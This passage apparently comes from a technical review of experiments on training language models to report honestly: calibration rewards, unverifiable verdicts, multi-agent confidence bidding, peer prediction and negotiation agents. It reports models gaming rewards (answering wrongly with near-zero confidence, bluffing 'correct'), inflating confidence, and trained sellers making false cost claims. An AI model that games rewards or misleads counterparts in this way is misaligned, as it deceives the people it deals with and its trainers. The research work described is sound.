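The simulations show that training does not always find honesty, even where honesty is a dominant strategy. No reward-based algorithm can prefer one of two reports that always earn the same, so the same problem applies to language models. Which report a model gives then depends on where it started. Multiplicative weights began with equal weights on every bid. If the losing agent had started with 99% of its weight on the honest bid, it would have stayed at least that honest. A language model may start with a tendency towards honesty from pretraining, or with a habit of exaggerating, and a weak incentive may leave either in place.

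The variety of training scenarios matters too. Each agent in the simulations faced the same rival throughout, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew new reservation prices for each bargain. The subsidized reward pays a seller the buyer's limit minus the seller's true cost whenever they trade. If the cost is $1 and the buyer's limit is always $2, claiming a cost of $1.10 earns as much as honesty. If limits are spread evenly between $1 and $3, the lie loses a sale in 5% of scenarios, or about three of the 64 in a training step. An algorithm that ranks attempts within each scenario would give those losses full weight, even though they are small. A trainer can make honesty strictly optimal on average by varying the opponents, without changing the reward.

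After every auction, the simulated algorithms learn what each possible bid would have earned, whereas a language model trained by reinforcement learning is scored only on the attempts it made. This difference could reverse the results. Aggarwal and colleagues cite experiments with Q-learning, which updates its estimate only for the action taken. Those agents learned to bid honestly in second-price auctions and colluded in first-price ones, the opposite of what Kolumbus and Nisan found. Simulations with one algorithm are therefore a poor guide to which auction would make a language model honest.

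The simulated agents report only numbers, so they can't persuade a rival or hint at a false cost. They also bid only in the auction they learned in, so their bids give no evidence about how a trained agent would behave anywhere else.

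## Training experiments: language models rewarded for honest answers

The simulated bidding algorithms sometimes failed to learn honest bidding even where it was a dominant strategy, and a language model may fail in the same way. The simplest test uses questions with known answers, because the trainer can score the model's confidence on every question.

### Scoring the confidence along with the answer

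Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer a question and then state the probability that its answer was right. The reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. This is the Brier score with a point added for success, which in an earlier example made an agent recommend the better of two fixes. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its real belief.

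The training questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from two paragraphs hidden among others. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained the same model by rewarding it only with one point for each right answer, and asked for its confidence only at test time. They also trained a classifier of the same size to predict when this comparison model was right. They tested every method on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

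| | HotpotQA: right answers | Calibration error | Brier loss | Other tests: right answers | Calibration error | Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Point only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Point only, confidence from classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Point and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

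The Brier loss of the model trained on points alone equals its share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. A model gets this result by claiming to be certain every time. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

A model that is right 62% of the time could reach a calibration error of zero by always stating 62% confidence, and its Brier loss would be about 0.235. The trained model's loss of 0.21 is only a little better. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time. The model therefore learned from the reward how often it is right overall and, to a lesser extent, which answers to trust.

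On the other tests, training halved the calibration error, but it was still 0.21. Always saying 50% would give a Brier loss of 0.25 on any test, and of these models only the one trained with the Brier score did better. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error outside training is often high, and that the model may still be highly confident in answers that contradict each other. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems and found a similar pattern. Its calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 with the point alone, and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.49.

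The improvement came mostly from the reward, although the models trained with the Brier score also wrote out an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the point-only model for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A warm-up on 500 written examples of the analysis before the mathematics training cut the calibration error on other subjects to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%.

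These figures compare stated confidence with results, not with the model's belief. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time may be misreporting a belief of 60%, or it may believe 90% and be overconfident. The Brier score penalizes both equally, so the experiment doesn't show which one training corrected.

### How a model can gain from wrong answers

Not every proper score can replace the Brier score in this reward. An honest model's average reward is p + G(p), where p comes from the point for a right answer and G(p) is the model's average score, the curve from the section on scoring rules. If this sum doesn't always rise with p, the model can earn more by swapping its best answer for a worse one. The table gives the average reward under three combinations.

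| Chance of being right | Point and Brier score | Point and double Brier score | Point and log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the log score, a model that has an even chance of being right loses 0.19 on average. It loses almost nothing if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence close to zero, and it gains by doing this whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The score makes it optimal for the model to state its confidence honestly, but the answer is useless. An agent rewarded with a Brier score for its chosen fix had the same incentive to steer the owner towards the fix that was sure to fail.

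Whether the problem arises depends on the slope of the curve. As the chance of being right rises from zero, the honest Brier score at first falls by one point per unit of probability, which the point for a right answer exactly offsets. The honest log score's slope steepens without limit as the chance approaches zero, so no fixed point is large enough for every question. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score. The point for a right answer must also be large enough for the weight on the score, which is why the double Brier score has the problem despite being bounded.

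Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models find this loophole. They trained three small open models on up to four sets of questions, including the mathematics set DeepMath-103K and their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table gives the share of right answers by the smallest Qwen model, which has 3 billion parameters. In HotpotQA, a question is easy if both needed paragraphs remain and hard if neither does.

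| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier or log score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Point and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Point and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Point and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Point and log score divided by 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

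When the reward scored the model's confidence but gave no point for a right answer, the model stopped giving right answers almost entirely, and some of its final answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a point for a right answer and the double Brier score, it lost more than half of its right answers on the hard HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on the easy ones, as the arithmetic predicts. Dividing the log score by 5.3 removes the incentive to give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 whenever the chance of being right is above about half a percent, and accuracy did not change.

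The loophole did little damage on the ordinary HotpotQA questions, with every paragraph present, where the point and log score together lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point. Tan and colleagues leave it to later work to explain when models find such a strategy. Stable accuracy in a trial run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound, since the same reward may fail on harder questions.

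Tan and colleagues also prove which rewards combine the two aims. Each is equivalent to a bonus that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones, plus an average over tests that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, with different penalties in different tests. By weighting some penalties more than others, a trainer can make the model lose more reward for overstating a belief than for understating it. One such reward gives a model that states confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the model's belief is 50%, stating 70% lowers its expected reward by 0.055 and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032, whereas under the Brier score either would lower it by 0.04.

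The trained models mostly followed this ordering. Those trained with the point alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence fell as the rewards penalized it more. But the reward in the example, which meets every condition in the proof, cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33%. Nothing in the proof explains this loss. It may come from the training process, since the reward for a right answer is small when the model is unsure. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out questions from the training datasets, so these figures don't show how the models would do on other tasks.

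They also left out a common step in the training algorithm. Methods of this type subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and the usual version then divides the result by how much rewards vary within the group. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of some type, and all its attempts at a question give the same answer with a confidence close to 0.7. Raising the confidence slightly increases the reward by 0.6 times the change when the answer is right, and reduces it by 1.4 times the change when the answer is wrong. Because the answer is right 70% of the time, these effects cancel on average and the confidence stays at 0.7. The division makes the gains and losses the same size, so the 70% of questions with right answers push the confidence towards 1. This is a milder form of the distortion that ranking produces.

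### Paying for a verdict that nobody can check

Many training rewards are based on a verdict rather than a stated confidence, and a checker may be able to confirm only one of the possible verdicts. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm this. No test can confirm "correct", because the program may fail on an input that nobody tried. If "correct" is rewarded whenever the tests find no bug, a model that sees a bug the tests miss can still say "correct" and get the reward.

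Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when training leads to this. Their reward gives b for answering "correct", r for answering "buggy" with an input that exposes a bug, and nothing for answering "buggy" with an input that doesn't. Let p be the share of the model's attempts to find an exposing input that succeed. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average and bluffing by answering "correct" earns b, so the reward favours honesty if pr is greater than b. If p is 0.7 and r is 1, honesty earns more when b is 0.5 but not when b is 0.8. As with guessing and abstaining, the model chooses between an uncertain reward and a certain one.

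They tested the rule on two 3-to-4-billion-parameter models that judged short Python functions, and on a 3-billion-parameter model that solved logic puzzles by saying whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In the puzzles, the model earns b for answering "it follows", even without a proof, and r for answering "it doesn't follow" if it lists everything that does follow. A seventh condition used school mathematics problems and replaced the bluff with "I don't know". Abstaining isn't dishonest, so this condition tests the arithmetic of the threshold rather than honesty.

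In all seven conditions, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing on most problems. Most runs with pr/b below 1 collapsed into bluffing, but some didn't. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the exceptions to honest attempts improving with practice before bluffs crowd them out. If p rises fast enough, pr/b passes 1 while the model still makes some honest attempts.

The training algorithm draws eight answers to a problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If h is the chance of an honest verdict, the update from one problem is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference between the average rewards for honest verdicts and bluffs. The factor h(1 − h) is 0.25 at h = 0.5 but about 0.02 at h = 0.02. A reward that favours honesty therefore has little effect once bluffs dominate, because few groups contain an honest attempt to compare with the bluffs.

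A control tested the explanation by giving the honest verdict a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's p. The average reward at the start was the same, but better attempts earned nothing extra. The table shows the share of held-out puzzles with the honest verdict "it doesn't follow" on which the model gave that verdict after 160 training steps.

| Puzzles and pr/b at the start | Checker | Random pay |
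| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step proofs, 0.95 | 68–85% | collapsed in all four runs |
| Three-step proofs, 0.92 | 20–47% | 0–0.2% |

Bottman and Oblomkov recorded their predictions for the second row before the runs finished. They predicted that the randomly rewarded runs would all collapse and that the checked runs would stay above them, and gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. The randomly rewarded runs all collapsed, the checked runs stayed above them, and none of the three checked runs recovered. The lack of recovery is weak support, because the simple threshold also predicts it. The gap between the two kinds of reward is better evidence, because the simple threshold does not distinguish between them.

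The honest class of problems isn't the only one that matters. On a correct program, "correct" is the right answer, and training on such programs pushes the model towards saying "correct" everywhere. A training step therefore makes the model more honest on buggy programs only if

pr/b > 1 + κ

where κ measures the strength of this push, and p now gives more weight to the problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. At first κ is large, and it shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs. Runs slightly above the threshold therefore became less honest before they became more honest, and on code they fell nearly to zero before recovering. A trainer who stopped such a run early would wrongly conclude that the reward teaches bluffing.

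When pr/b was 3, the rewards for buggy programs also moved both code models away from the optimum on correct ones. After training, they called about half of all correct programs buggy. That answer never earns anything on a correct program, because no input can expose a bug that isn't there, while answering "correct" always earns b. When pr/b was 2, the models judged correct programs about as well as before training.

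Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for the honest verdict and cutting it once the model's attempts have improved. In three runs on the three-step puzzles that began this way, the model stayed at least 67% honest after the reward ratio was cut to 0.92. When the same model was trained at 0.92 from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%. The tests used held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they don't show whether a model that learned to bluff about programs would bluff about anything else.

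Some evidence suggests that the bluffs were false reports and not mistakes. Before the reward training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity on the two-step puzzles, whether a statement followed. After honesty had collapsed, the classifier could still predict the right answer from that activity. If the activity reflects what the model believes, the model was stating the opposite of what it believed.

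### Confidence that wins approval

Lovén and colleagues tested their prediction that a model will overstate its confidence if the confidence also earns approval. They used a reward of

w_C × Brier score + w_A × chance of approval × value of the task

in 540 configurations. They didn't train a model on it. They used a method called Best-of-N, in which a model writes several outputs, the reward scores them, and the highest-scoring one stands as the answer. All five of their hypotheses held up, with effect sizes between 1.10 and 5.35, and two further families of open models gave the same result under a protocol fixed in advance. The results were also consistent with inflation that levels off as the weight on approval grows.

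An effect size is a difference in averages divided by the spread of the data, so it doesn't give the inflation in percentage points. If a model's stated confidences hardly vary, an increase of two points can produce a very large effect size. Lovén and colleagues also caution that the upper figures come from counting each output separately, which makes the effects look larger than averaging by task does.

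Best-of-N shows which of a model's existing outputs a reward favours, so it can confirm that the reward ranks inflated reports above honest ones in text a real model writes. But it can also produce inflation that has nothing to do with approval. Suppose a model believes its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, and its outputs all give that answer, but some state a confidence of 0.6 and others 0.8. If the reward scores confidence against the actual result, best-of-N selects 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. The average selected confidence is then 0.74 even if w_A is zero, and any effect of approval has to be measured against that baseline.

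The method can't show what training would do, because it never changes the model's parameters. Selection can only pick a confidence level that already appears in one of the outputs, whereas training could lead the model to make reports it had never made. Selection also can't create a habit of inflating confidence that carries over to conversations in which nobody approves anything.

### Cancelling the gain from being selected

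*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar conflict among several agents. Six language-model agents each offer a contribution to a task and state the probability that it is useful, and a coordinator uses the two with the highest stated probabilities. Each selected agent earns one point. As with the owner's approval bar, an agent just below the cutoff can gain the whole point by slightly overstating its probability.

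Their rule, audited pivot scoring, changes an agent's reward in four ways:

- It subtracts the one point that being selected is worth.
- It checks a random share of all contributions and scales up the resulting payments to make up for the unchecked ones.
- It charges a selected agent for the value that the others lose by its selection, as in a VCG mechanism, and credits it if a check finds its own contribution useful.
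- It adds the Brier score.

They first computed the best report in 50 constructed cases, each with an agent whose belief lay close to the cutoff. With selection as the only reward, every agent whose belief was below the cutoff did best by falsely reporting one above it. With a Brier score added, this was true of 28% of them, and with the full rule it was true of none. The calculation involved no language model. The result for the full rule depends on the rule subtracting exactly what selection is worth, and the 28% depends on the weight on the Brier score and how close the agents' beliefs are to the cutoff.

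Zhou and colleagues gave 200 web-search tasks to copies of two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described the payoffs, and asked them to state their confidence. When selection was the only incentive, the models stated confidence 0.22 higher on average than after a neutral request. In another test, they could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without pointing out the best one. The table shows how many of the agents that belonged below the cutoff reported high enough confidence to cross it.

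| Reward | Without calculator | With calculator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection only | 95.8% | not tested |
| Selection and Brier score | 51.6% | 75.3% |
| Brier score, with the gain from selection subtracted | not tested | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | not tested | 0.8% |

When the reward favoured lying, more models lied with the calculator than without it, although the two tests also differed in other ways. When the reward favoured honesty, the calculator let the models see that honesty earned more. Nobody tested the full rule on models without a calculator, so the result doesn't show that they would work out for themselves that honesty earns more reward.

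Subtracting the gain from selection was almost enough, as Boutilier's scheme of charging for approval would suggest. On some measures it did better than the full rule. For example, it reproduced the selection that honest reports would have given on 92.5% of tasks, compared with 85.5% for the full rule. The extra term in the full rule protects against mistakes in estimating the gain. Suppose there is one place, the agent believes 0.60 and its rival has reported 0.65. If the agent claims 0.66, it loses 0.0036 in Brier score. The full rule also subtracts 0.65 for displacing the rival and adds only 0.60 on average for the agent's own contribution, a further loss of 0.05. If the designer has underestimated the value of selection by 0.02, lying raises the agent's reward under the simpler rule but not under the full one.

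In a computed test with the estimate 5% off, the full rule still reproduced the honest selection on 46.5% of tasks, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule. Both rates are too low to reassure a designer who can't say what selection is worth to an agent. Random checks also make payments more variable. If each contribution has a 10% chance of being checked, nobody is checked in more than half of all rounds, and payments on the web-search tasks vary about 15 times as much as they would if everybody were checked. This doesn't affect an agent that computes averages, but it would affect a training algorithm that learns from individual payments. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any models, and they treated the confidence a model gave before it was told the payoffs as its real belief.

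### Training without known answers

All the rewards above require someone to check at least some answers. Qiu and colleagues instead used peer prediction, which rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps a separate expert model predict another model's answer. In their main training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to deceive by using 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then tried to reverse the effect without using any correct answers.

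Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. An expert model with 135 million parameters provided the predictions. Qiu and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, collected 120,000 such pairs, and trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This restored most of its lost accuracy on held-out questions from the same set. For comparison, they also built pairs using a judge model's grades. Peer prediction with the small expert did better than both grading by the same small model and grading by a judge about 50 times its size.

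The damaged model learned from a fixed collection of answers that other copies had written. It never received a score for its own answers, so it couldn't find answers that score well without being true. The experiment therefore shows that the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones well enough to train on. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that a model pursuing the score would choose to be honest. The same training had little effect on a model that hadn't been trained to deceive.

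Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to evaluate models without training them, and found that weak experts often work better than strong ones. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Grade from the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
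| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, and they are higher for averages over whole subjects. Their explanation for the pattern is that a strong expert can often predict the second answer without the first, so the first adds little. A weak expert has to rely on the first answer and does much worse if it is misleading. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

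Grading has the opposite weakness. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, its grades were worse than guessing at separating honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked with an expert less than a hundredth of the models' size. It also kept its advantage with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. Peer prediction was less reliable outside the sciences. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, near zero in the humanities and negative in general knowledge.

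Peer prediction can also reward deception when many of the models lie. In tests with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive copies, and results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion among the models as an open problem. Three of the four copies in the training experiment were honest, but a trainer who has no correct answers may not know whether most of the models supplying the scores are honest.

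## Training experiments: language models that negotiate and persuade

The confidence rewards in the last section scored a statement. Developers usually train negotiating agents on *outcome rewards*, which score the result, such as the sale price or whether the listener agreed. An agent can often improve the result by misleading the other side. Researchers have trained language models on outcome rewards, and have also tried changing the reward to favour honesty.

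### Bargaining before training

Miceli-Barone and colleagues first tested five models as released. Two copies of a model bargained over one of ten groceries for up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask. For a kilo of rice, the seller's reservation price lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so every pair could trade at a profit.

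In the four conditions, both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew only its range. Each model played eight bargains for every combination of good and condition, 320 in all. When at least one side lacked information, GPT-5.2 compared the transcript with the true limits and scored honesty on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier.

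Almost all the bargains ended in a sale. The side that knew both limits got the smaller share of the gap between them, although theory predicts that it will take most of the gap because it can hold out for a price just inside the other side's limit. The table shows the informed side's share, counting failed bargains as zero, and its honesty score.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
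| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers, since the informed side moved towards the uninformed side's first offer. Suppose the rice limits are $1.65 and $2.55. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has little reason to ask for more than $2.55, but a buyer who knows only the seller's range might open at $1.20. If they then meet halfway, they trade at about $1.88, which is below an equal split by 25% of the gap between their limits. Actual prices in this condition were below an equal split by 8% to 21% of the gap.

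A score near 1 means that the informed side made misleading claims without quite lying. Some claims were plain lies. In a bargain where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 wrote "I can't go below $2.30" and sold it for $2.30. The informed side's misleading claims didn't win it the larger share. The experiment can't show whether dishonest models earn more than honest ones, because each model bargained with a copy of itself, so all five inevitably earned about half the gap on average.

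### Training one side for profit

They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with its written reasoning switched off. The reward was the trained side's share of the gap, or zero if there was no sale. In the main runs, they trained only the side that knew both limits, against an untrained copy. They used GRPO and CISPO, two algorithms that differ in how they limit the size of each update. The table shows changes from the untrained model under the condition used in training, with prices and profits as shares of the gap.

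| Trained side | Change in price | Change in own profit | Change in honesty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Training therefore taught the informed side to use its advantage. The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, and the untrained buyer's average share fell from 63% of the gap to −3%. The sale rate also fell, by 13 percentage points under GRPO and 28 under CISPO. Every pair could have traded at a profit, so each lost sale wasted the whole gap. The CISPO seller had the largest fall in honesty and the largest rise in price, but the smallest rise in profit, because it drove away so many buyers.

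The habit carried over to bargains in which neither side knew the other's limit, a situation only slightly different from training, and there it reduced the profit that the sellers had been rewarded for. Prices rose by nearly half the gap, but the GRPO seller's profit fell by 0.10 and the CISPO seller's by 0.28. Their honesty scores fell by 0.74 and 0.85.

Price and honesty still fell, but by less, when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the buyer on the rewards themselves instead of their ranks. Price fell by between 0.37 and 0.40, compared with about 0.45 under ranking. Honesty fell by 0.30 under GRPO and 0.18 under CISPO, compared with 0.35 under ranking.

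The experiment gives stronger evidence of harder bargaining than of more lying. In one example, the untrained model and a model trained to play both sides bargain over 5 kg of salt, which the buyer values at $6.17. The trained seller opens with "I'm looking for a fair price that benefits both parties" and asks for $7.00. The untrained seller opens just as blandly but asks for $5.50. The judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained one 2. The trained seller makes no claim about its cost in its first message, so the judge may have counted the high price as dishonest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the wording stayed bland while the offers became more extreme. Some scores for untrained opponents also changed by about 0.1, so only the larger changes clearly reflect the training.

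They also trained a single network to play both sides. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and deals became less common. When the trained network played the seller or both sides, total gains fell by 4% to 14% of the gap in the conditions where at least one side lacked information.

### A reward that ignores bad deals

Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave the agent a negative reward when it traded at a loss. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tried a reward without this penalty in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Each side knew only its own price limit. The negotiators made binding offers through software commands and could send messages separately, so a program could calculate the result without interpreting the conversation. In half of the 800 test scenarios for each pairing, no price suited both sides, so the right decision was to walk away.

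They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, bargained with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and received

reward = 0.5 × valid messages + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of the gap

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The last term is zero if the agent walks away, and also zero if it trades at a loss. Suppose a bag of rice costs the seller $1.60 and the buyer won't pay more than $1.50. Selling at $1.40 loses the owner 20 cents, but the last term is the same as for walking away.

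The table shows the smaller model's results. The first two columns give its share of the gap as a buyer when it reached a deal, and the last two show how often it sold at a loss when no price suited both sides.

| Stage | Buyer's share, GPT-4.1 | Buyer's share, o3-mini | Sales at a loss, GPT-4.1 | Sales at a loss, o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 22.4% | 11.2% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
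| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| After reward training | 20.4% | 11.6% | 4.00% | 6.50% |

After imitation training, the model held out for good terms but closed fewer deals. Reward training recovered the lost deals but reversed the improvement in terms. Sales at a loss were most common against o3-mini, which the model had not faced in training. The larger model's share of the gap also fell back, but it almost never sold at a loss at any stage, so this reward doesn't always lead to bad deals.

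Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues trace both failures to the equal treatment of walking away and trading at a loss. This explains the sales at a loss better than it explains the smaller share. The reward is still higher for a larger share, and a buyer that gets 20.4% of the gap in every bargain receives no more reward from this term than one that gets 40.8% in half of them. Halving the share therefore raised the model's reward only if the model also more than doubled its rate of deals or gained on the other terms.

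The consistency term may have contributed. The agent loses half of it by accepting an offer worse than one it had already rejected, and the other half by proposing terms worse for the opponent than terms the opponent had already rejected. Each mistake lowers the reward by 0.25, as much as a quarter of the gap. A model that haggles for ten turns can make both mistakes, neither of which is possible if it accepts the first offer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for trading at a loss, more varied opponents, and teaching the model to respect its limit before rewarding it for profit.

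Their comparison of five leading models, in 15,000 negotiations, shows what a reward for profit would favour. OpenAI's o3 got the largest share both as buyer and as seller, and closed the most deals. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then lowered its price quickly enough to make the sale. It could do this without lying, because an opening price isn't a claim about cost. The study didn't measure honesty, so it doesn't show whether the messages sent with these prices were misleading.

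### Subtracting a penalty for false claims

A trainer who invents the bargain knows the seller's cost and can remove the gain from lying about it. Suppose, as in the original rice sale, that the buyer believes the seller's stated cost r and the two split the difference. Let c be the true cost, v the buyer's limit and p the price. The trainer can use

reward = (p − c − λ|r − c|) / (v − c)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Each cent of overstatement raises the price by half a cent and costs λ cents, so honesty earns the most whenever λ is above 0.5. With λ = 0.6, a cost of $1 and a limit of $2, an honest seller gets 0.50. One that claims $1.40 gets 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46.

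Miceli-Barone and colleagues' reward divides the seller's profit by v − c, the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's cost. A penalty for overstating the cost must be divided by the same gap, or it will be too small when the gap is small. Suppose the limit is $1.40, the true cost is $1.00, and the trainer subtracts 0.6 points per dollar of overstatement. A seller that claims a cost of $1.20 and sells at $1.30 gets 0.75 − 0.12 = 0.63, more than the 0.50 it would get by being honest. Dividing the penalty by the gap as well reduces the reward for lying to 0.45.

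The penalty doesn't depend on probabilities or on the buyer's honesty. Like VCG payments, it works with an algorithm that ranks attempts. The trainer can compare every claim with the truth, so it doesn't need to raise the penalty to make up for missed lies, as a marketplace with occasional inspections must.

In conversation, the formula applies only to numerical claims. The bread seller claimed a floor of $2.30, which was 98 cents above its real limit, and a program could calculate that difference. But the seller also wrote that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and someone has to judge how false that is. A seller can also avoid the penalty by saying nothing about its cost. If it asks for $1.90 without explanation, it keeps the profit and loses no points, so the reward makes silence and high prices optimal. The seller's owner may be happy with this, but the reward doesn't lead the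 seller to reveal its cost.

After training, nobody calculates the penalty. A shopkeeper's real cost is in private records, so neither the buyer nor the marketplace can compare it with the agent's claim. The agent's parameters also stop changing, so the penalty affects a real sale only through habits the agent learned in training. An owner who kept training the agent on its real sales would know the true cost, but would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

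### Rewarding a seller for what the buyer believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model with a penalty based on the listener's beliefs. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows five facts: the house is small, it has a garage and a basement, it has no backyard, and the neighbourhood is noisy. Another language model estimates what the buyer believes about each of them before and after the conversation. The measure, *belief misalignment*, is

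(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of seller's messages

If each belief is either right or wrong, the distance is the number of wrong beliefs. The score is 0.5 if a buyer starts with two wrong beliefs and has four after the seller's fourth message. It is negative if the conversation leaves the buyer better informed. Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the score to run from 0 to 1.

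Twenty people rated the deception in 60 conversations from this task and three others. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. Unlike that count, it can catch a true statement that gives a false impression. But it misses some omissions. If the buyer already wrongly assumes that the neighbourhood is quiet and the seller avoids the subject, the buyer's belief doesn't change and the seller isn't penalized.

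Their general method rewards task success and penalizes deception, but they label their most successful run as minimizing deception only, with belief misalignment as the reward. They trained on about 9,700 examples from the housing task and held out 2,400. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. KTO, REINFORCE and PPO are training algorithms.

| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
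| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for the task (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded for the task and for less deception (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded for less deception (REINFORCE) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Rewarded for less deception (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction. Compared with the base model, where their own training started, the reduction is 74%. They write that it came without a significant sacrifice in the task, although the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The scores vary a lot between conversations, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.26, but averages over thousands of test examples would be much more precise.

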